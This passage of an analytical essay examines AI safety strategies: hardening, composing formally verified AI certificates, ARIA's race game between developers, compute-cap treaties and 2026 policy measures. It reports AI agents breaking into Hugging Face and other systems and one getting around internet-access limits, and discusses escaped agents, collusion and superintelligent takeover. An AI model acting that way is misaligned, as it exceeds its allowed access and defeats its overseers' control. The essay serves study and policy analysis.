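Hardening could still delay a catastrophe by raising the level of ability an AI needs to cause one. The length of the delay depends on the speed of AI progress. Suppose hardening meant that a catastrophic attack required an AI with a time horizon eight times as long. At the rate METR estimated in January 2026, a doubling every 131 days, AI would make up the difference in about 13 months. Even a hundredfold difference would last less than two and a half years. Time horizon is only a rough measure of the ability to attack,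 but AI will overcome any fixed advantage if progress continues at anything like this pace.

The extra time from hardening also shortens the acute risk period only if something else ends that period. Suppose that, without hardening, somebody could cause a global catastrophe from 2030 onwards, and that a treaty or a reliable way of controlling AI will remove the danger in 2035. If hardening delays the start to 2032, the period lasts three years instead of five. If no treaty or control method ever arrives, the period still starts two years later but never ends.

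Hardening is also valuable if it lowers the risk of catastrophe in each dangerous year. Reducing the annual risk from 5 to 2 per cent, for example, would reduce the risk over five years from about 23 to about 10 per cent.

Yudkowsky could reply that these figures assume an attacker of limited ability. A superintelligence would choose whichever route the defenders had neglected, including routes no human has thought of, and people might not survive to repair the gap. Defending every known route might therefore delay defeat very little. This is a strong reply in the case of superintelligence, and it explains why he insists on prevention.

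Supporters of hardening can answer that the first dangerous systems will probably be much weaker than that. Some may be ordinary models in the hands of criminals or hostile states. Others may be AI agents that escape their developers' control and need other people's computers to run on. Every machine they cannot break into makes them easier to contain. People can also begin hardening systems now, without waiting for a theory of Friendliness or a treaty, and the work would be worth doing even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

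Both replies are sound because they concern different opponents. The case for hardening is good against the AI of the next few years but poor against a superintelligence, so it supports verified defences as a way to gain time. Control over computing hardware is the only measure discussed here that might prevent a superintelligence from being built, and it would need laws or agreements as well as proofs. Buterin took a similar view in January 2025, writing that if AI beyond human level might be only a few years away, speeding up defence would not be enough, and people would also have to slow down the most dangerous work.

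## Do separately certified systems add up to a safe whole?

Each certificate in the staged plan covers one system and treats everything else as its surroundings. As organisations certify more systems, those surroundings come to include other AI controllers, which can change the conditions a certificate relies on. Dalrymple's 2024 examples were that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity and that vaccine research changes the course of an epidemic. If one AI system advised on lockdowns and another ran the grid, both could meet their specifications while a sudden lockdown pushed demand outside the range covered by the grid system's model.

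Regulators who add up the risks of separate deployments would miss this danger, because each certificate limits only the harms in its own specification. Dalrymple wanted specifications during the programme to focus on harm that a system might cause from within. That was a reasonable start, but it left out harm that arises between systems.

### Promises that depend on other promises

The standard way to combine proofs is *assume-guarantee reasoning*. Engineers prove that each component meets its guarantee provided its surroundings meet theirs, and then combine the guarantees. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) traces the method to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli in 1985. The method saves work because engineers can check each system separately. Ten systems with 1,000 possible states each have 10³⁰ combined states, far too many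 to check one by one.

Let A₁ and A₂ be what two components assume, and G₁ and G₂ what they guarantee. Let A be what the combined system assumes about the outside world, and G what it should guarantee. Besides the proof for each component, engineers have to show two things:

- G₁, G₂ and A together imply A₁ and A₂, so every component gets the conditions it needs.
- G₁ and G₂ together imply G, so the separate promises are enough for the whole.

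Separate certificates may be circular, with each system's limit applying only while the other system stays within its own. Suppose two AI controllers share a cable that can carry 1 GW, and each is certified to draw at most 0.5 GW as long as the other does the same. If both draw 0.8 GW, they overload the cable, but neither violates its certificate, because the condition in each certificate is not met.

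Engineers can rule this out if there is a delay between the controllers. If both start at or below 0.5 GW, and each sets its next draw based only on what the other has drawn so far, neither can be the first to exceed the limit. The proof is an induction like the one for the lift. If the controllers react to each other at the same instant, there may be no first one to exceed the limit, and the argument fails. Capucci and Myers build the delay into their basic model, in which a machine's output depends on its present state and an input can affect only what happens next.

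Even then, a small fault can void both guarantees. If one pushes a controller to 0.6 GW for a second, the other controller's guarantee no longer applies, and then the first one's doesn't either. Neither certificate includes a way to restore them. A system that has to survive small faults needs guarantees that weaken gradually.

### How feedback can magnify a small disturbance

A gradual promise limits how strongly one system responds to another. Let |x₁| and |x₂| be the furthest that two systems have strayed from their targets so far, and suppose engineers have proved that

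|x₁| ≤ 1.2|x₂| + 1

|x₂| ≤ 0.7|x₁| + 1.

The numbers 1.2 and 0.7 are the *gains*, which measure how strongly each system responds to the other. The 1 at the end of each line allows for disturbances from outside. If system 2 is at rest, system 1 stays within 1 of its target. When both are running, putting the second line into the first gives

|x₁| ≤ 1.2(0.7|x₁| + 1) + 1 = 0.84|x₁| + 2.2.

So 0.16|x₁| is at most 2.2, and |x₁| is at most 2.2 / 0.16 = 13.75. If the equipment breaks when |x₁| reaches 5, a certificate that assumed system 2 was at rest would be correct but would not guarantee safety once system 2 was running.

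This is a case of the *small-gain theorem*, which gives a bound whenever the product of the gains is below 1. Here the product is 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84. If the second gain were 0.9, the product would be 1.08, and the last step would give |x₁| ≤ 1.08|x₁| + 2.2. This inequality is true for every x₁, so it gives no bound.

The pair may still be safe when the theorem gives no guarantee, because the gains measure how strongly the systems respond but not in which direction. If each pushes the other further the same way, the deviations can grow without limit. But if system 2 pushes back against system 1, and both respond gradually to steady disturbances, x₁ settles within 2.2 / 2.08, or about 1.06. The theorem's condition is therefore sufficient for safety but not necessary, and a regulator who required it would forbid some safe combinations.

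The same reasoning extends to many systems. If each system's gains with respect to all the others add up to at most 0.8, and outside disturbances add at most 1, no system strays further than 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5. With 1,000 systems and equal gains, each gain could be at most about 0.0008. A new system adds to the total for every existing system that responds to it, so it could use up the margin that older certificates rely on, even if the older systems haven't changed. Someone would have to set and enforce the 0.8 limit for the whole collection, because no operator can work it out from its own domain.

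### What the theorems cover so far

Before the ARIA programme began, participants at a workshop asked whether safety proofs of the components could be combined into a proof of global safety. Dalrymple listed this in his thesis as an open question for the theory teams. Researchers have since answered parts of it.

Capucci and Myers, whose work ARIA funded, studied certificates called *Lyapunov functions*, which assign a number to every state of a system, like the height of a ball in a bowl. The number is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else. If it always falls as the system moves, the system tends back towards rest, and engineers can prove this without solving the equations of motion. If other systems can disturb this one, the number must still fall unless the disturbance is large enough to prevent this.

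Connecting systems can use up some of this tendency to return to rest. In the framework of Capucci and Myers, the amounts used up add together, and the combined system is provably stable only if enough of the tendency remains. In a simplified example where the tendency has a strength of 1, two connections that each use 0.3 leave 0.4, and the proof succeeds. If each connection uses 0.6, the total exceeds the available strength, and the proof fails even though each component still has a valid certificate.

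Capucci and Myers also prove that a certificate for a simplified model carries over to a more detailed one if the simplified model correctly tracks the detailed one's behaviour. This could let engineers replace a whole power station with a few equations when they study its effect on the grid. But the worked example for Lyapunov functions joins two systems in sequence, so the second cannot disturb the first. They also leave practical software to future work.

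In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023) combined neural networks they had trained themselves. In their test, a simulated agent had to cross a floor of nine rooms without touching a wall, while random noise disturbed every step. When they trained one network for the whole journey, they could not prove any useful bound on its chance of success. They then split the journey into shorter legs, trained a network for each, and searched for a route made of legs they could verify.

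The route they found had three legs, with proven success rates of at least 72.3, 61.5 and 74.5 per cent. Multiplying these gives a proven success rate of at least about 33 per cent for the whole journey. Failures don't have to be independent for this to hold, because each leg's guarantee applies from every point where the previous leg might successfully end. The real success rate was probably much higher, since none of the plotted journeys hit a wall.

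A 33 per cent guarantee is a real advance over none, but it would be useless for a power station. To guarantee 99 per cent over three legs, each leg would need a guarantee of about 99.7 per cent, and over 100 legs each would need about 99.99 per cent. The networks also took turns, so no two ever acted at the same time. Controllers in a city would be a harder case because they would run at the same time and respond to one another continuously.

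In the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann still lists "a library of composability results" among the theory teams' intended outputs. Combining proofs also requires companies to tell one another what their systems assume and guarantee, which may reveal commercial secrets. She suggests adapting cryptographic methods that let an outsider check a certificate without seeing the sensitive information behind it.

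### The Iberian blackout

Electricity grids have always combined separately regulated parts. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed in a cascade that took about 90 seconds, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. The Spanish grid lost 25,638 MW and the Portuguese grid 5,900 MW, all of their load. Operators needed 16 hours to restore power in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

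ENTSO-E (2026), the association of Europe's transmission operators, published a 49-member expert panel's final report on the Iberian blackout on 20 March 2026. The panel blamed many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid drops in output and generators that disconnected themselves. PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* counts at least 15 factors.

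Voltage depends partly on *reactive power*, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. When the voltage rises too far, a generator disconnects to avoid damage. If that generator was absorbing reactive power, its disconnection raises the voltage further, and the next generator may disconnect too. Enough of these disconnections bring down the grid, even though each one protects a machine.

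pv magazine reports that several conventional generators broke the rules by failing to meet their reactive-power requirements. Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, also had serious weaknesses, though pv magazine does not describe them as rule breaches. The operator had no real-time measurement of the gap between the reactive power it needed and what generators supplied, and its staff switched important voltage-control equipment on and off by hand, which slowed the response.

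Other parts of the grid could follow their rules and still not help control voltage. Industry associations, in a statement carried by Strategic Energy (2025), said that renewable generators "were not legally allowed to participate" in voltage control. The associations had an interest in saying so, but Spain's later actions support their claim. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that on 12 June 2025 the authorities changed the operating procedure so that renewable plants could contribute. Heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* explains that the final report also recommends that solar plants help to control voltage.

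It is less clear whether every renewable plant behaved properly. PV Tech took ENTSO-E's factual report of October 2025 to mean that renewables neither started nor accelerated the collapse, but that report did not analyse root causes. The final report did, and pv magazine says it assigns some responsibility to renewable plants, along with conventional generators, Red Eléctrica and the regulatory environment.

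The blackout exposed two weaknesses that a collection of certified systems could share. The grid relied on generators to behave as required, but the operator wasn't checking this in real time, and the rules kept some plants from providing a service the whole grid needed. The blackout is an imperfect example of compliant parts failing together, because some generators missed their requirements, and it involved no AI controllers with formal certificates.

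For an assume-guarantee proof, engineers would have had to name who was responsible for holding down the voltage and show that the combined efforts of those responsible were enough. A runtime monitor could have raised the alarm when generators fell short. Neither would have helped if the model had covered only frequency, as in the 50 Hz example.

### Harm that no single system causes

Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators* notes that the panel recommended better oversight and coordination. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has long argued for starting with oversight and coordination. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers and regulators. An inspector can measure a valve's reliability, but can't tell from the valve whether the chemical plant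 is safe.

One of her examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in December 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, which the software registered as touchdown, and it shut off the engines while the lander was about 40 metres up. The legs and the software had each done what their designers specified.

Assume-guarantee reasoning could have caught this mistake. The software assumed that a signal from the legs meant touchdown, and engineers who tried to prove that the legs guaranteed this would have failed. But they would first have had to know that the signal was worth modelling. Leveson's answer is to start with the accidents the whole system must avoid and work out what each part may do. The staged plan works in the opposite order, starting with single domains and connecting them later.

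AI systems can also interact through their choices, which are harder to model than signals from landing legs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the resulting failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination can happen even when all the systems have the same goal. Two self-driving cars making way for an ambulance can block it if one pulls left and the other right. Conflict arises when systems have different goals, for example when two companies' agents each won't give up battery capacity during a shortage.

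There is already some evidence of collusion (cooperation that harms outsiders) in pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations after such software became widely available. In areas with two or three competing stations, profit margins rose only where all of them had adopted it. The researchers inferred from price patterns which stations used the software, so the evidence is indirect. But if they are right, an auditor who examined one station's program, or tested it against a competitor that set prices by hand, might have found nothing wrong.

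A proof could rule out particular failures of this kind, for example if every car had to follow the same rule for ambulances. But it could hardly cover every way thousands of learning systems might come to cooperate or conflict, especially if their owners kept updating them.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues (2025) describe a slower danger that could arise without any AI disobeying anyone. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. If AI replaced people in these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to them, and voting or consumer choice might not make up for the loss. The changes could also reinforce one another. For instance, a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies would have less need to please voters and more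 reason to write laws that suited the companies.

Certificates for single systems offer little protection against this process. A state could replace its clerks, tax inspectors and police one department at a time with AI systems that all met their specifications. Certification might even speed the process up by making each replacement safer.

The argument is speculative, because nobody has observed a society in which AI does most of the work. People could also use their political power, while they still have it, to keep a share of the income and control. But Ammann raises the concern about ARIA's own technology. In the revised thesis, she asks whether institutions can absorb verified AI without people losing the means to keep those institutions aligned with their interests.

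### Does a global specification bring back the problem of values?

One remedy is to write a specification for the whole collection of systems. But the staged plan started with single domains partly because a narrow specification avoids the question of what people want overall, which made Friendly AI difficult.

Some global rules can also be written without defining what a good future looks like, such as a cap on how strongly systems may respond to one another or a common rule for making way for ambulances. People with very different values could accept both, because nobody gains from a runaway feedback loop or a blocked ambulance.

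Other rules have to favor some parties over others. In the earlier grid example, the backup controller disconnects 0.5 GW of demand when two power stations fail together. The grid meets the terms of its certificate whichever customers lose power, but a hospital, a water company and a factory may each have certified systems that assume a steady supply. Those assumptions can't all hold if there isn't enough electricity, so somebody has to rank the customers. Grid operators already do this with lists of protected sites. People can write such lists without a complete theory of human values, and can change them after a bad experience.

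Ammann hopes that specifications will be "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection", which resembles Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. A global specification would therefore still require working out what people would want on reflection, but the problem is milder if the specification expires, because regulators can revise it at each renewal.

The problem is much harder if the aim is to prevent gradual disempowerment. A specification would have to define how much influence people should keep, and over what. Regulators might require that at least half of national income go to human workers, but a government could meet that target by paying people for work that gave them no influence. Regulators might also require a person to approve every important decision, but people who approved thousands of AI recommendations a day would have little control. Closing each loophole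 would bring the definition closer to a full account of a good human society, which domain specifications were meant to make unnecessary.

### How a singleton avoids the problem, and what that costs

A friendly singleton would avoid most of these conflicts. Its grid and hospital controllers would serve the same goal, so they would have no reason to compete for electricity, and it could set one rule for all cars. It would probably still consist of many parts or copies, and its designers would have to prove that these worked together. But the designers could choose all the parts, and would not depend on assurances from rival companies or uncertified systems.

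The drawback of a singleton is that a mistake in its goal affects everything. Compare a singleton that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal flaw with 1,000 separate systems that each have the same chance and each control a thousandth of the economy. The expected loss is 0.1 per cent of the economy in both cases. If the flaws are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the separate systems is flawed, but only about a 1 in 100 million chance that more than ten are. With separate systems, people would probably suffer some damage but would very probably survive to repair it. With the singleton, they would probably suffer none but would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing everything.

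This advantage of separate systems shrinks if they share a hidden flaw, because the odds then move back towards those of the singleton. ARIA's common modelling language would make proofs easier to combine, but an error in the shared tools could affect every system built with them. Regulators could require independently built models and checkers for the most dangerous domains, though it would then take more work to prove that the systems fit together.

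## What if others keep building unverified general AI?

A certificate for a grid controller covers one controller on one grid. It doesn't show that someone else's general AI is safe, and a perfectly controlled grid would be little help if that AI caused a pandemic. Both strategies therefore need a way to deal with developers who never seek a proof. The build-first plan was to win the race against them, and the staged plan originally relied on an agreement with them. Hardening doesn't require an agreement, but it would probably only delay a superintelligence.

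ARIA no longer expects an agreement to come soon enough. MIRI once hoped to win the race but now campaigns for a treaty. Both positions depend on what would make developers hold back. Dalrymple tried to work this out with a small game-theory model in Appendix B of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024).

### A race between two developers

Two players each choose once between *safe* design, using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees, and *mainstream* design, building unverified general AI. Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. One of them then wins the race. Winning with mainstream AI and no accident is worth 1. An accident is worth 0 to both players, whoever causes it.

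ARIA used these inputs:

- The risk of an accident is 0.6 per cent if safe design wins and 50 per cent if mainstream AI wins.
- A player who chooses safe design has a 5 per cent chance of beating one who does not. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- The loser keeps 10 per cent of the value if mainstream AI wins, but 99 per cent if safe design wins, because the winner is expected to share.
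- Safe design earns 16.9 per cent of mainstream returns for ten years. After that the acute risk period is over, and returns rise to the full amount.
- Players discount future returns by 5.33 per cent a year, a US interest rate at the time.

The first step is to find how much of the mainstream value a player keeps by choosing safe design. If α₀ is the share earned in the early years, T the number of those years and γ the present value of £1 due in a year, the retained share is

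α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

With γ = 1/1.0533, γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, so about 60 per cent of the present value of all future returns comes after the tenth year. Safe design keeps all of that and 16.9 per cent of the other 40 per cent, for a total of 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595, or about 0.66. Earning a sixth of the income for ten years therefore reduces the total value by about a third.

The four payoffs follow from this. If both players choose safe design, the winner gets 0.663 and the loser 0.657, for an average of 0.66, and the small accident risk hardly changes it. If only one player chooses safe design, that player can expect

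0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.08,

where the first term comes from winning and the second from losing to mainstream AI that happens not to cause an accident. The other player can expect

0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.657 = 0.51.

If neither chooses safe design, each can expect 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 0.28.

| A player's expected payoff | The other chooses safe design | The other chooses mainstream |
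|---|---|---|
| The player chooses safe design | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| The player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

### When does holding back pay?

Each player does best by matching the other's choice. If the other chooses safe design, doing the same yields 0.66 rather than 0.51, and if the other chooses mainstream AI, joining the race yields 0.28 rather than 0.08. Both "all safe" and "all mainstream" are therefore *Nash equilibria*, outcomes in which neither player can gain by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Both players prefer mutual safety, but a player who chooses safe design when the other doesn't gets the worst result in the table.

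How much trust is enough? Suppose a player thinks the other will choose safe design with probability *p*. Choosing safe design gains 0.66 − 0.51 = 0.15 if that turns out to be right, and loses 0.28 − 0.08 = 0.20 if it turns out to be wrong. Safe design is the better choice only if

0.15*p* > 0.20(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be at least 57 per cent.

Trust is not enough if players think mainstream AI is fairly safe. Let *q* be the accident risk of mainstream AI. A player who races while the other holds back can expect 0.95(1 − *q*) + 0.03, which exceeds the 0.66 expected from mutual safety when *q* is below about 34 per cent. Mutual safety then stops being an equilibrium, and the game becomes a *prisoner's dilemma*. Both players would do better by holding back together than by racing each other, but each would do even better by breaking the agreement while the other keeps it. If *q*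 is above about 93 per cent, safe design is the better choice whatever the other player does, so the players need no agreement.

Dalrymple hoped that ARIA's programme would move the world from a hopeless game to a stag hunt. Dalrymple assumed that people in 2024 expected the 30-year wait mentioned earlier, with safe design earning only 3 per cent of mainstream returns in the meantime. On those figures, holding back together is worth 0.23 to each player, less than the 0.28 from racing, so neither would want an agreement. After a successful programme, people would expect a 13-year wait and 6 per cent of mainstream returns. Holding back together would then be worth 0.53, more than the 0.50 from breaking the agreement.

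That is only just a stag hunt. A player with those beliefs would gain 0.03 by trusting the other correctly and lose 0.20 by trusting wrongly, so they would need to be about 87 per cent confident in the other player, not 57. The 57 per cent figure follows from what Dalrymple expected to be true after a successful programme, ten years at 16.9 per cent. But players act on what they believe when they sign, so 87 per cent is more relevant to an early agreement.

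The same numbers also apply to the build-first plan. If the rival is sure to race, a careful developer does better by choosing safe design than by racing too only if safe design leaves it at least a 37 per cent chance of winning. ARIA assumed 5 per cent. Yudkowsky estimated in 2001 that Friendliness would add at most a tenth to the work, which would have made the race nearly even. If ARIA's figure is closer to the truth, a team that chooses safe design gives up most of its chance of winning.

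### Which inputs matter most?

The 50 per cent accident risk is assumed rather than estimated from evidence. ARIA called it "minimally confident" and argued in a footnote that, with two possible outcomes, the least presumptuous choice is to give each a probability of one half. That may be a fair way to express ignorance, but developers have their own opinions. A developer that puts the risk of mainstream AI at 10 per cent can expect a payoff of 0.89 from racing against a partner who holds back, and only 0.66 from keeping the agreement. If the partner knows the first developer's view, it should expect to be left behind and will race as well, even if it is far more worried about the risk. The agreement needs every party to believe that the risk is above about a third, so the most optimistic developer can prevent it.

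The result depends just as much on a less conspicuous assumption, that the winner would share. If the loser in a world of safe design kept only 10 per cent, as under mainstream AI, mutual safety would be worth 0.36 and breaking the agreement 0.48. Mutual safety remains an equilibrium only if the loser keeps at least about half. ARIA justified its figure of 99 per cent by saying that safe design, as it defined the term, would be multilateral. But a proof that an AI system stays within its specification does not oblige its owner to share the profits. Developers would have to agree to share them in a contract or treaty, and trust it to last as long as the winner had the advantage.

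A player may also break the agreement out of impatience. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, which is common for business investments, the early years count for more and safe design retains only 49 per cent of the value, so breaking the agreement is slightly better than keeping it. At 1 per cent, safe design retains 92 per cent, and a player needs to be only about 32 per cent confident that the other will keep the agreement. A government that cares about the next century may therefore see the choice as a stag hunt, while a company that has to satisfy its investors sees it as a prisoner's dilemma.

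This result also depends on the ten-year acute risk period ending, because almost all of the retained value of 0.66 comes from the years afterwards. If the period never ended, safe design would yield 16.9 per cent for ever, and both players would prefer to race.

By contrast, the 0.6 per cent accident risk of safe design hardly matters. Even if false world models raised it to 20 per cent, both sides choosing safe design would remain an equilibrium. This favours the staged plan, because an agreement can make sense without nearly perfect guarantees, provided they are much better than the alternative and cheap enough to use.

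The model also has only two players. Suppose a developer has five rivals, all of whom must hold back for the agreement to work, and the payoffs stay the same. The developer then needs to be 57 per cent confident that all five will hold back. If their decisions are independent, each rival has to be about 89 per cent likely to hold back. Such decisions are rarely independent, because one defection gives the others a reason to follow, and some rivals might hold back because others have.

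On the other hand, companies in one country are subject to a government that can change the payoffs. If mainstream AI has an accident risk of 20 per cent, a company gains about 0.14 by breaking the agreement, so a larger penalty would remove the incentive to break it. No authority can impose such a penalty on the United States and China, so the two-player model fits rival states better than rival companies.

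### Why inspection changes the game

Players in ARIA's model choose once and cannot react to each other. Real developers may notice that a rival has broken an agreement and resume their own work. Suppose they have an 80 per cent chance of noticing early enough to rejoin the race on equal terms. The expected payoff for a player who trusts a cheat then rises from 0.08 to 0.24, and the cheat's falls from 0.51 to 0.32. The confidence needed to choose safe design falls from 57 per cent to about 10 per cent.

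Inspection can also make an agreement hold between players who are optimistic about AI risk. If both put the accident risk of mainstream AI at 20 per cent, mutual safety is not an equilibrium without inspection, but it becomes one with a 39 per cent chance of catching a cheat in time. These figures come only from extensions of a very simple model, and "in time" may mean within weeks if a takeoff is fast. Still, they suggest that working on ways to check an agreement can achieve as much as working to make safe AI more profitable.

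In this calculation, the honest player deters cheating by being ready to build dangerous AI itself, which is an ugly threat. A treaty with other penalties, such as cutting off a cheater's supply of chips, would be safer.

### What could inspectors check?

Dalrymple wanted developers to be able to check each other's proofs. ARIA's tools were open-source partly because they were meant to become a worldwide platform on which developers could confirm that one another's AI systems complied with international norms. Separate patents on the pieces would have hindered this. If an American company claimed that its system stayed within an agreed limit, a Chinese company could run the checker itself instead of trusting an American inspector.

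Zero-knowledge proofs, one of the cryptographic methods Ammann has in mind, could protect trade secrets. But a valid certificate shows only that one system complies. It can't show that every system has been declared, so a developer could present a certified system while training an uncertified one in another building.

One way to close this gap is to build the check into the hardware that every advanced AI needs. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that people can control even an AI they do not understand if it has to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Cheap and very reliable hardware could check these proofs. AI chips could use the same idea to become *provably compliant hardware*, which would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet agreed rules. If every advanced chip worked this way, a developer could not escape the rules by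 moving to a secret building.

Some rules would be easier for such a chip to enforce than others. A limit on the total number of calculations in a training run is easy to state precisely, but a rule that the resulting AI must not help anyone make a pathogen needs a world model and a specification, both of which are difficult to produce. Tegmark and Omohundro claim that people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to define such guardrails. The later paper by Dalrymple, Tegmark and colleagues is far less optimistic about modelling social systems.

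A chip's owner also has physical access to it and can try to alter it. The millions of chips already in use were not built to require proofs, so compliant hardware would restrain developers only after it had replaced most of those chips, or if somebody kept track of them.

Most proposals for a treaty start with tracking computing power, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, a lot of electricity and a building that is hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ in 100 days. A hidden group of 100 chips would need about 27 years for the same work. Inspectors who can account for nearly all advanced chips therefore don't have to find every small laboratory. But in a country with a million such chips, failing to account for even 1 per cent would leave 10,000, enough to complete the whole run in 100 days.

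Campaigners began drafting treaties of this kind in 2023. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed principles from the treaties on nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons. *Taking control* (2023) proposed having regulators supervise development above one threshold and banning it above a higher one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combined existing proposals into a "Compute Pause Button".

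*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, is the most developed draft agreement. It would halt the advance of dangerous AI capabilities but let people keep using today's safe applications. Governments would cap the computing power used in a training run, track AI chips and verify what the chips were doing. Verification is central to the plan because the parties would not trust one another.

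A fixed cap becomes weaker as algorithms improve, as *Taking control* warned. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the rate assumed in the economic model described earlier, then after four years about 120 chips could do what 10,000 do now, and they would be much easier to hide. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but eventually it would cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This deals with the cause of the problem, but it is much harder to enforce than the cap, because a data centre can be detected from its electricity use, while a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads.

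Adopting the draft would also have serious drawbacks. Countries would give up some benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead in the field, and inspections might leak secrets. Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not exist yet.

Their draft requires less proof than either strategy. Inspectors would count chips and calculations, which they can do without a theory of Friendliness or a model of society. The numerical cap is not a quantitative safety guarantee, since nobody has proved that an AI trained below it is harmless. Guarantees would become useful later, as one way to decide whether development could safely resume.

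### Restraint in late 2026

Some developers independently paused part of their work in 2026. In July, many of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused more work in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, and said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

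These pauses show that companies will accept delay after a serious scare, but they are weak evidence that companies would accept the bargain in ARIA's model. Two weeks without any returns would reduce the total value in that model by about 0.2 per cent, whereas safe design reduces it by 34 per cent. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, and rivals had no way to check.

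**The White House accord.** On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document on the control of frontier AI. According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The monitoring should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unauthorized access to systems.

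The accord has no legal force, penalties or supervising agency. According to Mondaq, it also did not specify what the auditors must test or who they would be. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December, set minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committees meet by the same day, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against.

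Independent auditors are still a step towards verification, because they could give outsiders a reason to believe what a company says about its models. But they will examine whether a company's controls work as intended, not how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. The accord also does not limit how powerful an AI its signatories may build, or bind anyone who did not sign.

Other American measures rely on existing law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that in June the president ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" of officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), this group is considering whether liability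 law can hold AI companies to account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices.

The FTC could make the accord somewhat less voluntary, because it has treated broken public promises as deception in other industries. Liability might make companies more careful about ordinary accidents, but it cannot deter a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue, which is the kind of accident in ARIA's model.

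**The European Union** has the strongest legal powers of the four. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order its developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The 10,000-chip training run described above would exceed that threshold.

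Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act does not require them to prove an upper limit on the probability of harm. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to meet these duties, accepts risk estimates in words or rough scores as well as numbers. The Act also mainly covers models that companies offer in the EU, so a developer that used a dangerous model only in its own laboratories elsewhere might never come under it.

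**The United States and China.** In September, the two governments agreed to hold what the US government calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent listed its aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and opening a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

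At the summit on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent added that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those restrictions are a competitive measure that may slow Chinese developers but doesn't limit American ones. Neither government has announced a cap on training or a right to inspect the other's data centres.

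| Measure | Who takes part | Who can enforce it | What developers have to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | OpenAI and Anthropic, each for its own work | Nobody outside the company | Nothing to outsiders |
| White House accord | Six US companies | No agency, though consumer law may apply to broken promises | An auditor's view that internal controls work |
| EU AI Act | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU | The European Commission | Tests, risk assessments and incident reports |
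| US–China dialogue | The two governments | Nobody | Nothing, as the governments exchange information |

None of the four requires a quantitative safety guarantee or requires developers to keep unverified general AI out of use. In terms of ARIA's model, the players are still choosing mainstream design, with more supervision than before.

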